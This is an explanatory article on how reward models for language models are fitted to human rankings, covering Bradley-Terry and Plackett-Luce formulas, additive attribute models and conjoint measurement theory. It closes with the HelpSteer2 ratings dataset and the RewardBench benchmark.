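# Reward models fitted to human rankings of AI responses and the assumptions they make

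## How human rankings are turned into a reward

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that gives a response to a prompt a single score. Developers of large language models use it in place of human graders because paying people to grade every response a model produces during training would be too expensive. It is part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF is now one stage of a longer process that also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check.

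Many of the things people want from a response are attributes, or named properties that someone can score, such as correctness, helpfulness, a suitable tone and a reasonable length. The overall reward might be a weighted sum of these scores. Whether people's rankings have that form is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how raters' choices become numbers.

### What raters see and produce

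A rater sees a prompt and one or more responses to it. In the simplest task, the rater chooses between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a screen from Anthropic's early work, in which the rater talks with a model and picks one of two answers.

Ranking several responses at once produces more comparisons than judging a single pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses orders every pair of them, which gives K(K−1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. These comparisons are far from independent, because they share a rater and a prompt and each response appears in K−1 of them. A dataset can therefore hold much less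 evidence than its number of comparisons suggests. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned accidental features of the training examples and did worse on new ones. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging over them.

The third format is a rating on a scale. InstructGPT's contractors also scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether it had particular faults, such as invented facts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that comparisons come naturally to people but carry less information than absolute ratings, which are harder to collect. A comparison doesn't distinguish a pair of responses that would both be rated 2 from a pair that would both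 be rated 6.

Developers often discard the extra information in ratings. According to Lambert, they most commonly keep only which response scored higher, so a 5 against a 2 counts the same as a 4 against a 3. Meta included the size of the difference in the fitting formula for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) fitted one reward model to ratings and another to rankings to see how the choice of format affected the finished system.

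### From choices to scores

The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, often written σ. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that economists know the same formula as the binary logit model of choice.

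Fitting then means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, the sum over all pairs of

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the current model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the pair contributes log 0.731, or −0.31, to the log-likelihood. If the rater chose B, the pair contributes log 0.269, or −1.31. The second case lowers the log-likelihood more, and the fitting procedure adjusts the model more in response.

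If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose A, the best-fitting reward gap is log(73/27), almost exactly 1. This number measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The gap would be the same whether 73 people firmly wanted A and 27 firmly wanted B, or everybody wavered and leaned mildly towards A. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit that the usual fit treats the chance of a preference as an average over raters and ignores how much raters vary around it. In the paper's example, 51% of an audience prefers one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefers the other. The Bradley-Terry gap is then 0.04, about the same as for two responses that nobody could tell apart, even though always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of the audience unhappy.

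The Plackett-Luce model treats a whole ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all remaining responses, where r is a response's reward.

If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, their values of e^r are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first response is ranked first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. The second is then ranked above the third with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The order 1-2-3 therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49, while the reverse order has probability of about 0.02.

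With two responses, Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry. With three or more, splitting the ranking into pairs closely approximates Plackett-Luce. In the example, the three pairs have probabilities 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, whose product is 0.47. Treating the pairs as independent assigns about 13% of the total probability to cycles, such as 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, which no ranking can contain. InstructGPT's team used pairs, while the Starling models, according to Lambert, used a Plackett-Luce formula. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) covers both methods.

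### One score or a sum of attribute scores

Most reward models compute r with a modified language model. Developers remove the final layer, which would turn the model's internal state into words, and replace it with a small layer that outputs one number. The model reads the prompt and the response together, and the fitting procedure adjusts all its parameters until the numbers agree with the raters' choices. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. Such a model can represent very complicated preferences, but nobody can tell by inspecting it why one response scored higher than another.

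An attribute model works in two stages. People or a program first score the response on each attribute, and a formula then combines the scores. The simplest formula is linear:

reward = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the attribute scores and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. A weight is how much the reward changes when its attribute score rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and tone a weight of 0.2. Response A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for tone, and response B scores 2 and 3. Compared with B, A gains 1.2 from correctness and loses 0.2 from tone, so its reward is 1 higher. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference into a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences in attribute scores.

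An additive model is slightly more general than a linear one. It still adds up one term per attribute, but a term need not be a straight line, so the reward might rise with a response's length up to a few hundred words and then fall.

The two kinds of model are not sharply separate, because the last layer of a black-box model is usually a weighted sum too, though of internal quantities without names. Barreto and colleagues use such a sum on purpose. They write each person's reward as a linear combination of features that the model learns from the data, and they note that people may not be aware of these features in themselves. Linearity in learned features restricts preferences very little, since the features can be as complicated as needed, so it is a much weaker assumption than linearity in correctness, tone and length.

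A sum of named attributes can fail, or seem to fail, for four reasons, which people tend to confuse when they speak loosely of "independent attributes".

- Attributes may interact. A joke may improve a correct answer and make a wrong one more annoying, in which case humour has no single weight.
- Attributes may only be correlated in the data. If longer responses are also more often correct, the fit will struggle to tell which of the two raters liked, even if their preferences are perfectly additive.
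- Weights may change with the prompt. Tone presumably counts for more in a letter of condolence than in a bug fix.
- Weights may differ between people, so that a pooled model, with one set of weights for all raters, describes none of them well.

### What comparisons leave open

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their rankings can't determine any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a question about tax law changes neither the differences between those rewards nor the choice probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences under both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models.

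Rawat gives a small example in which an owner can keep or replace a machine with low or high mileage. The mileage corresponds to the prompt. Keeping a low-mileage machine has a true reward of 1, and replacing it has a true reward of −0.5. Rawat recovers rewards of 0.24 and −1.26. Both are too low by 0.76, but the gap of 1.5 between them is exactly right. In the high-mileage state, both recovered rewards are too high by 0.10, and the gap is again correct.

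So a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a proof does not mean that the poem is the better response. Developers can fix the zero point by convention, as InstructGPT's team did when it shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Because the zero point is arbitrary, attribute models cannot give a separate weight to a property of the prompt alone, such as the difficulty of the question. Such a property can still change the weight of another one. If correctness matters more on difficult questions, the score gaps between responses change, and this will show up in comparisons.

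The data determine the scale of the rewards only relative to the noise in people's choices. Doubling every reward would change a predicted preference of 73% to 88%, so the scale affects how well the model fits the data, and less consistent raters produce smaller weights overall. When two datasets give different weights, comparing the ratios between weights within each dataset is probably safer than comparing the weights themselves.

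### Two assumptions that come with the formula

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce also make assumptions that don't depend on what the reward represents. One is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other responses are available. This follows from the first-choice formula, because the sum in the denominator cancels when the chance of A is divided by the chance of B. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1, whether or not there is a third response.

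The formula fails when some responses are near-copies of each other. Suppose raters divide evenly between a short answer and a long one, and then a nearly identical copy of the long answer is added. If all three have equal rewards, the formula gives each a third of the first choices, so the short answer falls from 50% to 33%. But raters who preferred the short answer would presumably still choose it, and the two long answers would split the other half. Near-copies can easily occur when one model generates all the responses in a ranking.

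The other assumption is transitivity. If A has a higher reward than B, and B than C, then A has a higher reward than C and must win more than half of their comparisons. The formula implies a stronger condition, because differences in reward add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. Rawat notes that this goes beyond the consistency conditions economists normally test for in people's choices.

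Both assumptions concern what happens after each response has its number. They hold for an additive model and for the most elaborate black box alike. A cycle in the data, with A over B, B over C and C over A, is therefore evidence against giving responses a single score at all, and swapping a sum of attributes for a bigger network will not help. (Majorities can produce such cycles even when every individual rater is consistent.)

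### How well a model fits, and how well it could

The most common measure of fit is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out response pairs that a model puts in the same order as people did. It is easy to interpret but ignores confidence, so a reward gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 3. The log-likelihood on held-out pairs accounts for confidence. A model that gives every pair even odds scores −0.69 per pair, and a useful model should score closer to zero. A further check is calibration, which means that responses given a 73% chance of winning should win about 73% of the time.

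These measures can disagree badly. A model that assigns a reward gap of 1 to every pair and is right 73% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a log-likelihood of −0.58 per pair. Doubling all its rewards leaves its accuracy at 73% but raises its predicted probability of being right to 88%, and its log-likelihood drops to −0.66, not much better than a coin toss. Tripling the original rewards lowers the log-likelihood to −0.86, which is worse than a coin toss.

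No model can reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree. If 73% of raters prefer A, the best possible prediction is A, and it will be wrong for 27% of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time when comparing four texts at once, where chance would give 25%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed on 77.3%.

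The ceiling for a reward model's agreement with human raters is usually higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other, such as 72.6%. Raters may disagree because each sometimes departs from a shared view, which a model could predict every time. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI-written travel plans, corrects for this with a formula that assumes all raters err at the same rate and in no particular direction. Its human raters agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which under the formula implies that a typical rater matches the underlying right answer 83.9% of the time. The study's model agreed with humans 60.3% of the time, or 68.9% after the same correction, which is about 82% of the typical rater's rate.

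Applying the two-way version of this formula to InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate gives a ceiling of about 84%, assuming every pair is equally contentious. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6%. The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine where the ceiling falls between these extremes, which requires judgments from several raters on the same pair.

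*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair. On average, 74.1% of the votes on a pair went to the more popular design, and the paper takes this as the accuracy of a typical single rater. It treats any model accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect, probably a sign that test answers leaked into training. However, small panels inflate such figures. Five votes always produce a majority of at least three, so five people tossing coins would average 69% by the same calculation. The 74.1% figure is therefore compatible with much less real agreement than it suggests.

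### Training on the reward

Once the reward model is ready, the language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, scaled by a constant β, for drifting too far from the original model, since the reward model is only reliable for responses like those that raters saw. A system can also generate several responses and use the reward model to pick the one with the highest score. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

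In the ideal outcome of penalised training, each response's probability is exactly its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt again has no effect, but the size of the reward gap between responses matters. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by about 55. Two reward models with identical pairwise accuracy can therefore produce quite different language models.

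## When a ranking can be written as a sum of attribute scores

Training depends on the gaps between rewards, but the classical theory of additive preferences starts only from the order in which a person ranks the options. It identifies when a sum of attribute values can reproduce this order. The economist Gerard Debreu gave one such condition in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), which appeared in print in 1960. With two attributes as the axes of a graph, curves can connect the options that a person finds equally good. Preferences are additive if stretching the two axes can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. Debreu relied on a geometrical result about such families of lines.

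In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a more general, algebraic theory. Wakker extended Debreu's theorem in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988), but argued that the algebraic approach is preferable. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic account for people who advise on decisions.

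Preferences over responses are additive in this sense if each attribute has a function v such that a person finds response A at least as good as response B exactly when

v₁(A) + v₂(A) + … + vₙ(A) ≥ v₁(B) + v₂(B) + … + vₙ(B).

The functions can have any shape, and only the order of the totals matters. Any increasing transformation of the totals therefore describes the same preferences, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory for students of multi-criteria decisions.

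### Preferential independence

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences over that group do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. For example, if tone is preferentially independent, someone who prefers a friendly tone to a neutral one in short answers also prefers it in long ones. If this independence holds for every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Every ranking that can be written as a sum of attribute scores has this property, because attributes on which two responses agree add the same amount to both totals and so do not affect which is higher.

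Bouyssou and Pirlot give a meal as an example of a violation. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so they have no preference between the wines that holds for every main course. Something similar may happen with the length of a response. Suppose a rater prefers long correct answers to short correct ones, because they explain more, but prefers short wrong answers to long wrong ones, because they waste less time. A sum would then have to satisfy

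v(long) + v(correct) > v(short) + v(correct)

v(short) + v(wrong) > v(long) + v(wrong).

The first line reduces to v(long) > v(short) and the second to v(short) > v(long). No function v of length, linear or nonlinear, can satisfy both.

According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. One could replace length and correctness with the amount of correct explanation and the amount of wrong text. Raters presumably want more of the first and less of the second, so a sum might fit well. Changing the attributes in this way is often useful in practice, but it makes additivity hard to refute because the new attributes already contain the interaction between the old ones.

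With three or more attributes, groups of attributes have to be tested as well as single ones. Suppose a rater always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, a warm tone to a neutral one and more detail to less. Each attribute passes on its own. But the rater would choose warmth over detail if the answer is wrong, and detail over warmth if it is right. The pair of tone and detail therefore fails, and no sum of attribute scores can reproduce the ranking. Five attributes form 30 groups, counting single attributes but not the empty group or the full set, although Bouyssou and Pirlot note that testing some of them is enough under suitable conditions.

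### Double cancellation with two attributes

With only two attributes, preferential independence is necessary but not sufficient. The table below shows how a rater might rank nine responses from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The ranking comes from Bouyssou and Pirlot, who use letters where the table uses correctness and tone.

| | Warm | Neutral | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Partly right | 2 | 5 | 8 |
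| Wrong | 6 | 7 | 9 |

In every row warm beats neutral and neutral beats curt, and in every column right beats partly right and partly right beats wrong. The order is therefore independent, but it isn't additive. If it were, the step from neutral to warm would have to be worth more than the step from partly right to right, because the partly right, warm response beats the right, neutral one. The step from curt to neutral would also have to be worth more than the step from wrong to partly right, because the wrong, neutral response beats the partly right, curt one. Going from curt to warm would then be worth more than going from wrong to right, and the wrong, warm response would beat the right, curt one. But the wrong, warm response comes sixth and the right, curt response comes fourth.

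The ranking violates a condition called double cancellation. Let a, b and c be levels of one attribute, and x, y and z levels of the other. If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x). To derive the condition for an additive order, write the two premises as sums, with v for the first attribute and w for the second:

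v(a) + w(y) ≥ v(b) + w(x)

v(b) + w(z) ≥ v(c) + w(y).

When we add the two lines, v(b) and w(y) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving v(a) + w(z) ≥ v(c) + w(x). In the table, a, b and c stand for wrong, partly right and right, and x, y and z stand for curt, neutral and warm.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's theorem for two attributes uses the Thomsen condition, which is double cancellation with exact ties in place of "at least as good as". This condition is enough when the levels of each attribute are graded so finely that a person can always find ties. The nine-response ranking has no ties, so it meets the Thomsen condition trivially and is still not additive.

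### Three or more attributes

With at least three attributes, the theorem no longer needs the Thomsen condition. Mutual preferential independence is sufficient under four technical conditions:

- The preferences form a weak order, which means that the person can compare any two responses and that the comparisons are transitive.
- At least three attributes are essential, meaning that a change in each of them sometimes changes what the person prefers.
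- Restricted solvability holds. If a response is better than some target at one level of an attribute and worse at another, an intermediate level makes it exactly as good. Yes-or-no attributes, such as whether code runs, often fail this condition, and so do lexicographic rules, under which no gain on a lower attribute makes up for a loss on a higher one.
- The Archimedean condition holds, so that enough equal steps along an attribute will pass any given level. It fails if a rater would accept any number of typing errors, each with the same small cost, rather than one invented fact.

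With a third attribute, the Thomsen condition can be derived instead of assumed. As before, a, b and c are levels of correctness and x, y and z are levels of tone. The third attribute is length. We assume the condition's two premises, that (a, y) ties with (b, x) and that (b, z) ties with (c, y). We then pick a length p, and solvability lets us find another length q that exactly compensates for moving from a to b, so that (a, y, p) ties with (b, y, q).

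Because correctness and length are jointly independent of tone, correctness a with length p is worth the same as correctness b with length q at any tone. The first premise makes (a, y, p) tie with (b, x, p), so (b, y, q) also ties with (b, x, p). Because tone and length are jointly independent of correctness, tone y with length q is then worth the same as tone x with length p at any level of correctness. So (a, z, p) ties with (b, z, q), (b, z, q) ties with (c, y, q) by the second premise, and (c, y, q) ties with (c, x, p). Hence (a, z) ties with (c, x). This proof needs a third attribute, so when there are only two, theorists have to assume the result.

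The theorem also shows that the only changes to the functions v that preserve the preferences are multiplying them all by the same positive constant and adding a separate constant to each. The weights therefore depend on the units of the attributes. If tone has a weight of 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same preferences give it a weight of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 100. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute is "more important". It is meaningful to ask about specific changes, such as whether going from a curt to a warm tone is worth more than correcting one small error.

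Real rankings are finite, so exact ties are rare and the elegant version of the theorem does not apply. A ranking can still be tested directly, because each stated preference is a linear inequality between unknown attribute values, and linear programming can determine whether all the inequalities can hold at once. Even when they can, the ranking may only loosely determine the values. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six options in which the best and worst levels of one attribute have values of 3 and 0, and the middle level can be either 1 or 2.

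### Why Bradley-Terry needs more than an additive order

The classical theory allows any increasing transformation of the sum of attribute scores. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* describes the central question as whether a rescaling that preserves the order can remove the interaction. Bradley-Terry rewards can't be transformed this freely, because the gaps between them determine how often one response beats another.

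Suppose the reward is correctness multiplied by depth. Correctness is 0.1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, and depth is 1 for a shallow answer and 3 for a deep one.

| Response | Product | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, shallow | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Wrong, deep | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Right, shallow | 1 | 0 |
| Right, deep | 3 | 1.10 |

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the last column is additive, and depth adds 1.10 whether the answer is right or wrong. Both columns put the four responses in the same order, so these preferences are additive by the classical standard.

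If the product is the Bradley-Terry reward, extra depth raises the reward of a wrong answer by 0.2, and raters prefer the deeper version 55% of the time. For a right answer, extra depth raises the reward by 2, and raters prefer the deeper version 88% of the time. An additive reward, such as the logarithm of the product, would give the same percentage in both cases, which for the logarithm is 75%. The product and its logarithm rank the answers in the same order, so only the frequencies of raters' choices can distinguish them.

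An interaction between attributes can reverse the order of responses or only change the gaps between their scores. In the earlier example, where long answers beat short ones when correct and lose when wrong, the order reverses, so no rescaling can turn the reward into a sum. In the product example only the gaps change, and the interaction exists only on the scale that Bradley-Terry imposes. Either kind of interaction could explain why a reward model doesn't fit as a sum, but the consequences differ. Picking the best of several responses to a prompt depends only on their order, so the additive logarithm would do as well as the product. Penalised training depends on the gaps too. With the penalty constant β at 1, the product reward multiplies the odds of a deep answer over a shallow one by 7.4 if the answer is right and by 1.2 if it is wrong, whereas the logarithm multiplies them by 3 in both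 cases.

Decision analysts similarly distinguish additive value functions from measurable ones, whose differences also represent strength of preference. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Smith (2022) recount a disagreement they had about this distinction. Dyer had described the value function in a 1998 study as both measurable and additive, and Smith objected that the study never mentioned measurability. Smith asked whether mutual preferential independence was enough for additivity, and Dyer agreed that it was, with a reservation about value functions that analysts define separately for each attribute. Differences in a Bradley-Terry reward are also meaningful, but they measure how consistently people rank one response above another rather than how strongly they prefer it.

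Pairwise accuracy cannot detect the interaction in the product example. Suppose half the test pairs compare deep and shallow right answers, and half compare deep and shallow wrong ones. The best additive model gives the deep version a 71.5% chance every time, which is the average of the two true probabilities. Both this model and the correct one always pick the deep version, so both have an accuracy of 71.5%. Their log-likelihoods differ, at −0.60 per pair for the additive model and −0.53 for the correct one. An additive model can match a more flexible one on accuracy and may still get the score gaps wrong.

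### Curved terms and apparent interactions

Weighted sums often fail to reproduce a ranking for reasons other than interactions between attributes. The UTA methods, which learn an additive value function from some of a person's preferences, allow each attribute to have its own curve. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with four options scored from 0 to 100 on two criteria. The options (100, 0) and (0, 100) tie for first place, (25, 75) comes second and (75, 25) comes third. To reproduce the tie, a weighted sum must give both criteria equal weight, but then all four options get the same total. With a cubic curve for each criterion, the totals are 0.5, 0.5, 0.46 and 0.33, which reproduces the ranking without any interaction.

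The original method divides the range of each attribute into segments and fits a straight line within each. Every stated preference becomes a constraint that the preferred option's total must exceed the other's. Since people contradict themselves, the method adds an error term to each total and uses linear programming to find the curves that need the smallest errors overall. Sobrie and colleagues replace the straight segments with smooth polynomials, which requires a more general kind of optimisation. They note that the known preferences often fit many functions, so analysts either choose a representative one or rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

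Their methods assume that more of an attribute is always better, or always worse. This is doubtful for length, and a modeller who expects an ideal length would have to drop the assumption. The model would still be additive as long as the ideal length is the same for every tone and level of correctness.

When attributes are correlated, a nonlinear effect of one attribute can easily look like an interaction between two. Suppose raters value extra length up to 300 words and are indifferent beyond that, for right and wrong answers alike. Wrong answers run from 100 to 300 words and right answers from 300 to 500. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find that length helps wrong answers and does nothing for right ones. This looks like an interaction between length and correctness, even though the preferences are additive. The analyst could tell the difference with wrong answers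 longer than 300 words and right answers shorter than 300, but the dataset contains neither.

Attribute correlation is a property of the responses, so an analyst can measure it without collecting preferences. In ordinary linear regression with two attributes, a correlation of 0.9 makes the variance of each estimated weight about five times as large as with no correlation, so the same precision requires about five times as many observations. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way, but the relevant correlation is between the differences in attribute scores within pairs. Removing the correlation does not make preferences additive. For example, if a gourmet's preferred wine depends on the dish, it will still depend on the dish after the gourmet has tasted every wine with every dish equally often.

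### Weights that move with the prompt or with the other responses

When preferences depend on context, a sum of attribute scores may describe them perfectly within each prompt, but with weights that differ between prompts. Suppose extra depth wins 88% of the time on technical questions and 55% of the time in small talk, regardless of the response's other attributes. These are the figures from the product example, but here a property of the prompt changes the weight of depth, and the response's attributes don't interact with each other. If technical prompts also attract more correct answers, an analyst who pools the prompts will find that depth counts for more in correct responses, and may report an interaction that isn't present in any rater's preferences.

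Weights may also depend on the other responses that a rater sees. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, model this with the linear context logit. It starts from the usual weighted sum and first-choice formula, but each weight shifts in proportion to the average attributes of the options on offer:

weights = θ + A × (average attributes of the options shown)

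Here θ is the list of base weights, and each entry in the table A is the amount by which the average of one attribute changes the weight of another attribute or its own weight. With five attributes, θ has 5 entries and A has 25. If every entry in A is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary one with fixed weights.

Tomlinson and Benson illustrate the model with restaurants described by price, speed of service and wine selection. The base weights on these attributes are −1, 1 and 1. When the average price of the options rises by one unit, the weight of speed falls by 1 and the weight of wine rises by 1, so a diner who cares about speed among cheap restaurants may ignore it among expensive ones. Steak Deluxe scores 1, 0 and 1 on the three attributes, and Château Caviar scores 1, −3 and 2. With the base weights, Steak Deluxe's weighted total is 2 higher. But the average price of these two restaurants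 is 1, so the weights become −1, 0 and 2, and Château Caviar's total is 2 higher.

Tomlinson and Benson applied such models to real choices and found that people offered oilier sushi showed more aversion to oiliness, and that people picked more expensive hotels when the hotels they were offered had high star ratings. They describe these findings as correlational. People who see highly rated hotels may have searched for them.

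The model violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives because adding a third option changes the averages, which changes the odds between the first two. Tomlinson and Benson distinguish this from a violation that pooling data can cause. If groups in a population have different fixed weights, their combined choices can violate the condition even though no individual's choices do.

If raters see only pairs, it can be impossible to tell whether attributes interact or whether the other response changes how much each attribute counts. In the product example, suppose raters instead weight depth by the average correctness of the two responses shown, and correctness by their average depth. For the right, deep response against the wrong, shallow one, the average correctness is 0.55 and the average depth is 2, so the gap is 0.55 × 2 for depth plus 2 × 0.9 for correctness, or 2.9. The product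 reward gives the same gap, 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, and some algebra shows that the two models agree for every pair. Showing a third response would distinguish them, because it changes the averages but not the products.

### What data the tests need

| Property | What to compare | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Curved term | Equal steps from different starting points on one attribute | At least three levels of the attribute, with the others fixed |
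| Interaction | The same step in one attribute at different levels of another | All four combinations of two levels of each, for the same prompt, with many votes per pair |
| Attribute correlation | Attribute scores with each other | Scored responses, without preferences |
| Context dependence | The same step on different kinds of prompt | Matched pairs of responses for each kind |
| Effect of other responses | The same two responses in different company | Overlapping sets of three or more |
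| Differences between raters | The same step for different people | Many judgements from each person |

Small differences can take many votes to detect. With 100 votes on each kind of pair, the difference between 55% and 88% in the product example is nearly five standard errors on the log-odds scale. If extra depth won 70% of the time for wrong answers and 75% for right ones, the difference would reach two standard errors only with about 640 votes on each kind of pair.

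Market researchers get such data from conjoint analysis. They make up product descriptions by combining levels of price, size, brand and so on, and ask people to rate them or choose between them. Because the researchers decide which combinations appear, they can make the attributes uncorrelated and include products that nobody sells. Five attributes with three levels each already give 243 combinations, so most studies use only some of them. For example, a study of correctness, tone and length might use four of the eight possible responses: right, warm and long; wrong, curt and long; right, curt and short; and wrong, warm and short. Every attribute is balanced against every other, but the long responses are exactly those in which correctness and tone are both good or both bad. Researchers therefore couldn't distinguish a preference for length from an interaction between correctness and tone.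 They can estimate the weights from such a small design only by assuming that there are no interactions.

Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain designed combinations. Language models write the responses, and two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many attributes at once. Models trained to be helpful seldom produce a deep, courteous answer that is completely wrong, or a correct one that is rude. Most pairs get one vote or a few, and most responses appear with only one set of competitors. Tomlinson and Benson similarly note that choice data in general typically don't include observations from every possible set of options.

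Developers could come closer to a conjoint design by editing responses, for instance by inserting an error into a correct answer or rewriting it in a colder tone. But changing one attribute at a time is harder in a response than in a product description. An answer can hardly gain depth without getting longer, and each added sentence may contain a mistake.

If attribute levels don't repeat, a flexible enough additive model can fit any transitive ranking. For example, if every response in a dataset has a different word count, a length function of unrestricted shape can give each response whatever value its rank requires, with the scores for all other attributes set to zero. A good fit is therefore evidence of additivity only if the shape of the curves is restricted or the model predicts comparisons that were not used to fit it.

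## HelpSteer2: five human ratings combined with fixed weights

The simplest additive model multiplies each attribute's score by a fixed weight, the same for every prompt and rater, and adds the results. In 2024, NVIDIA trained language models on a reward of this kind, built from a dataset of human ratings called HelpSteer2. The paper *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, the reward models and the weights.

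### Ratings first, rankings second

HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The team removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because its annotators weren't expected to judge them. Most of the responses came from NVIDIA's own models.

At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is an overall judgement. The other four attributes come from an earlier dataset, introduced in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Correctness means the response includes all the relevant facts and no errors, and coherence means it is clear and consistent. Complexity is the expertise needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail in it.

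The team measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements most. In the final data it is 0.791 for helpfulness, 0.793 for correctness, 0.548 for verbosity, 0.428 for coherence and 0.427 for complexity. The figure for coherence is low partly because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4 on it, which left annotators few real differences to agree about.

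These figures describe ratings that the team selected for agreement, so ordinary users would probably agree less. Kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465 in the first batches. Clearer instructions helped raise it, but the team also kept only the three most similar annotations of each response and dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. In all, the team left out about half of the annotations.

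The original release contains ratings but no rankings. When the team needed pairs for direct preference optimization, it treated the response with the higher helpfulness score as preferred and discarded ties, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,150 training pairs. These derived rankings ignore the other four attributes, so they can't show how people trade them off.

### Five outputs and one benchmark

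The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the human ratings. Because the ratings have a fixed scale, the predictions are comparable across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry rewards.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions, one on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, and one on Meta's Llama 3 70B. The first scored 92.0% on the RewardBench benchmark and topped its main leaderboard on 12 June 2024. The second scored 88.8%.

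Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, collected 2,985 pairs of responses, each with a chosen and a rejected response, to measure the pairwise accuracy of reward models. The pairs fall into four categories:

- Chat mostly compares responses from a strong model with responses from a much weaker one.
- Chat Hard has subtler pairs, including rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
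- Safety rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also answering harmless questions that contain alarming words.
- Reasoning compares correct code and mathematics with versions that contain mistakes.

The overall score is the average of the four category scores. Chat has 358 pairs and Reasoning 1,431, so a Chat pair counts about four times as much as the average Reasoning pair.

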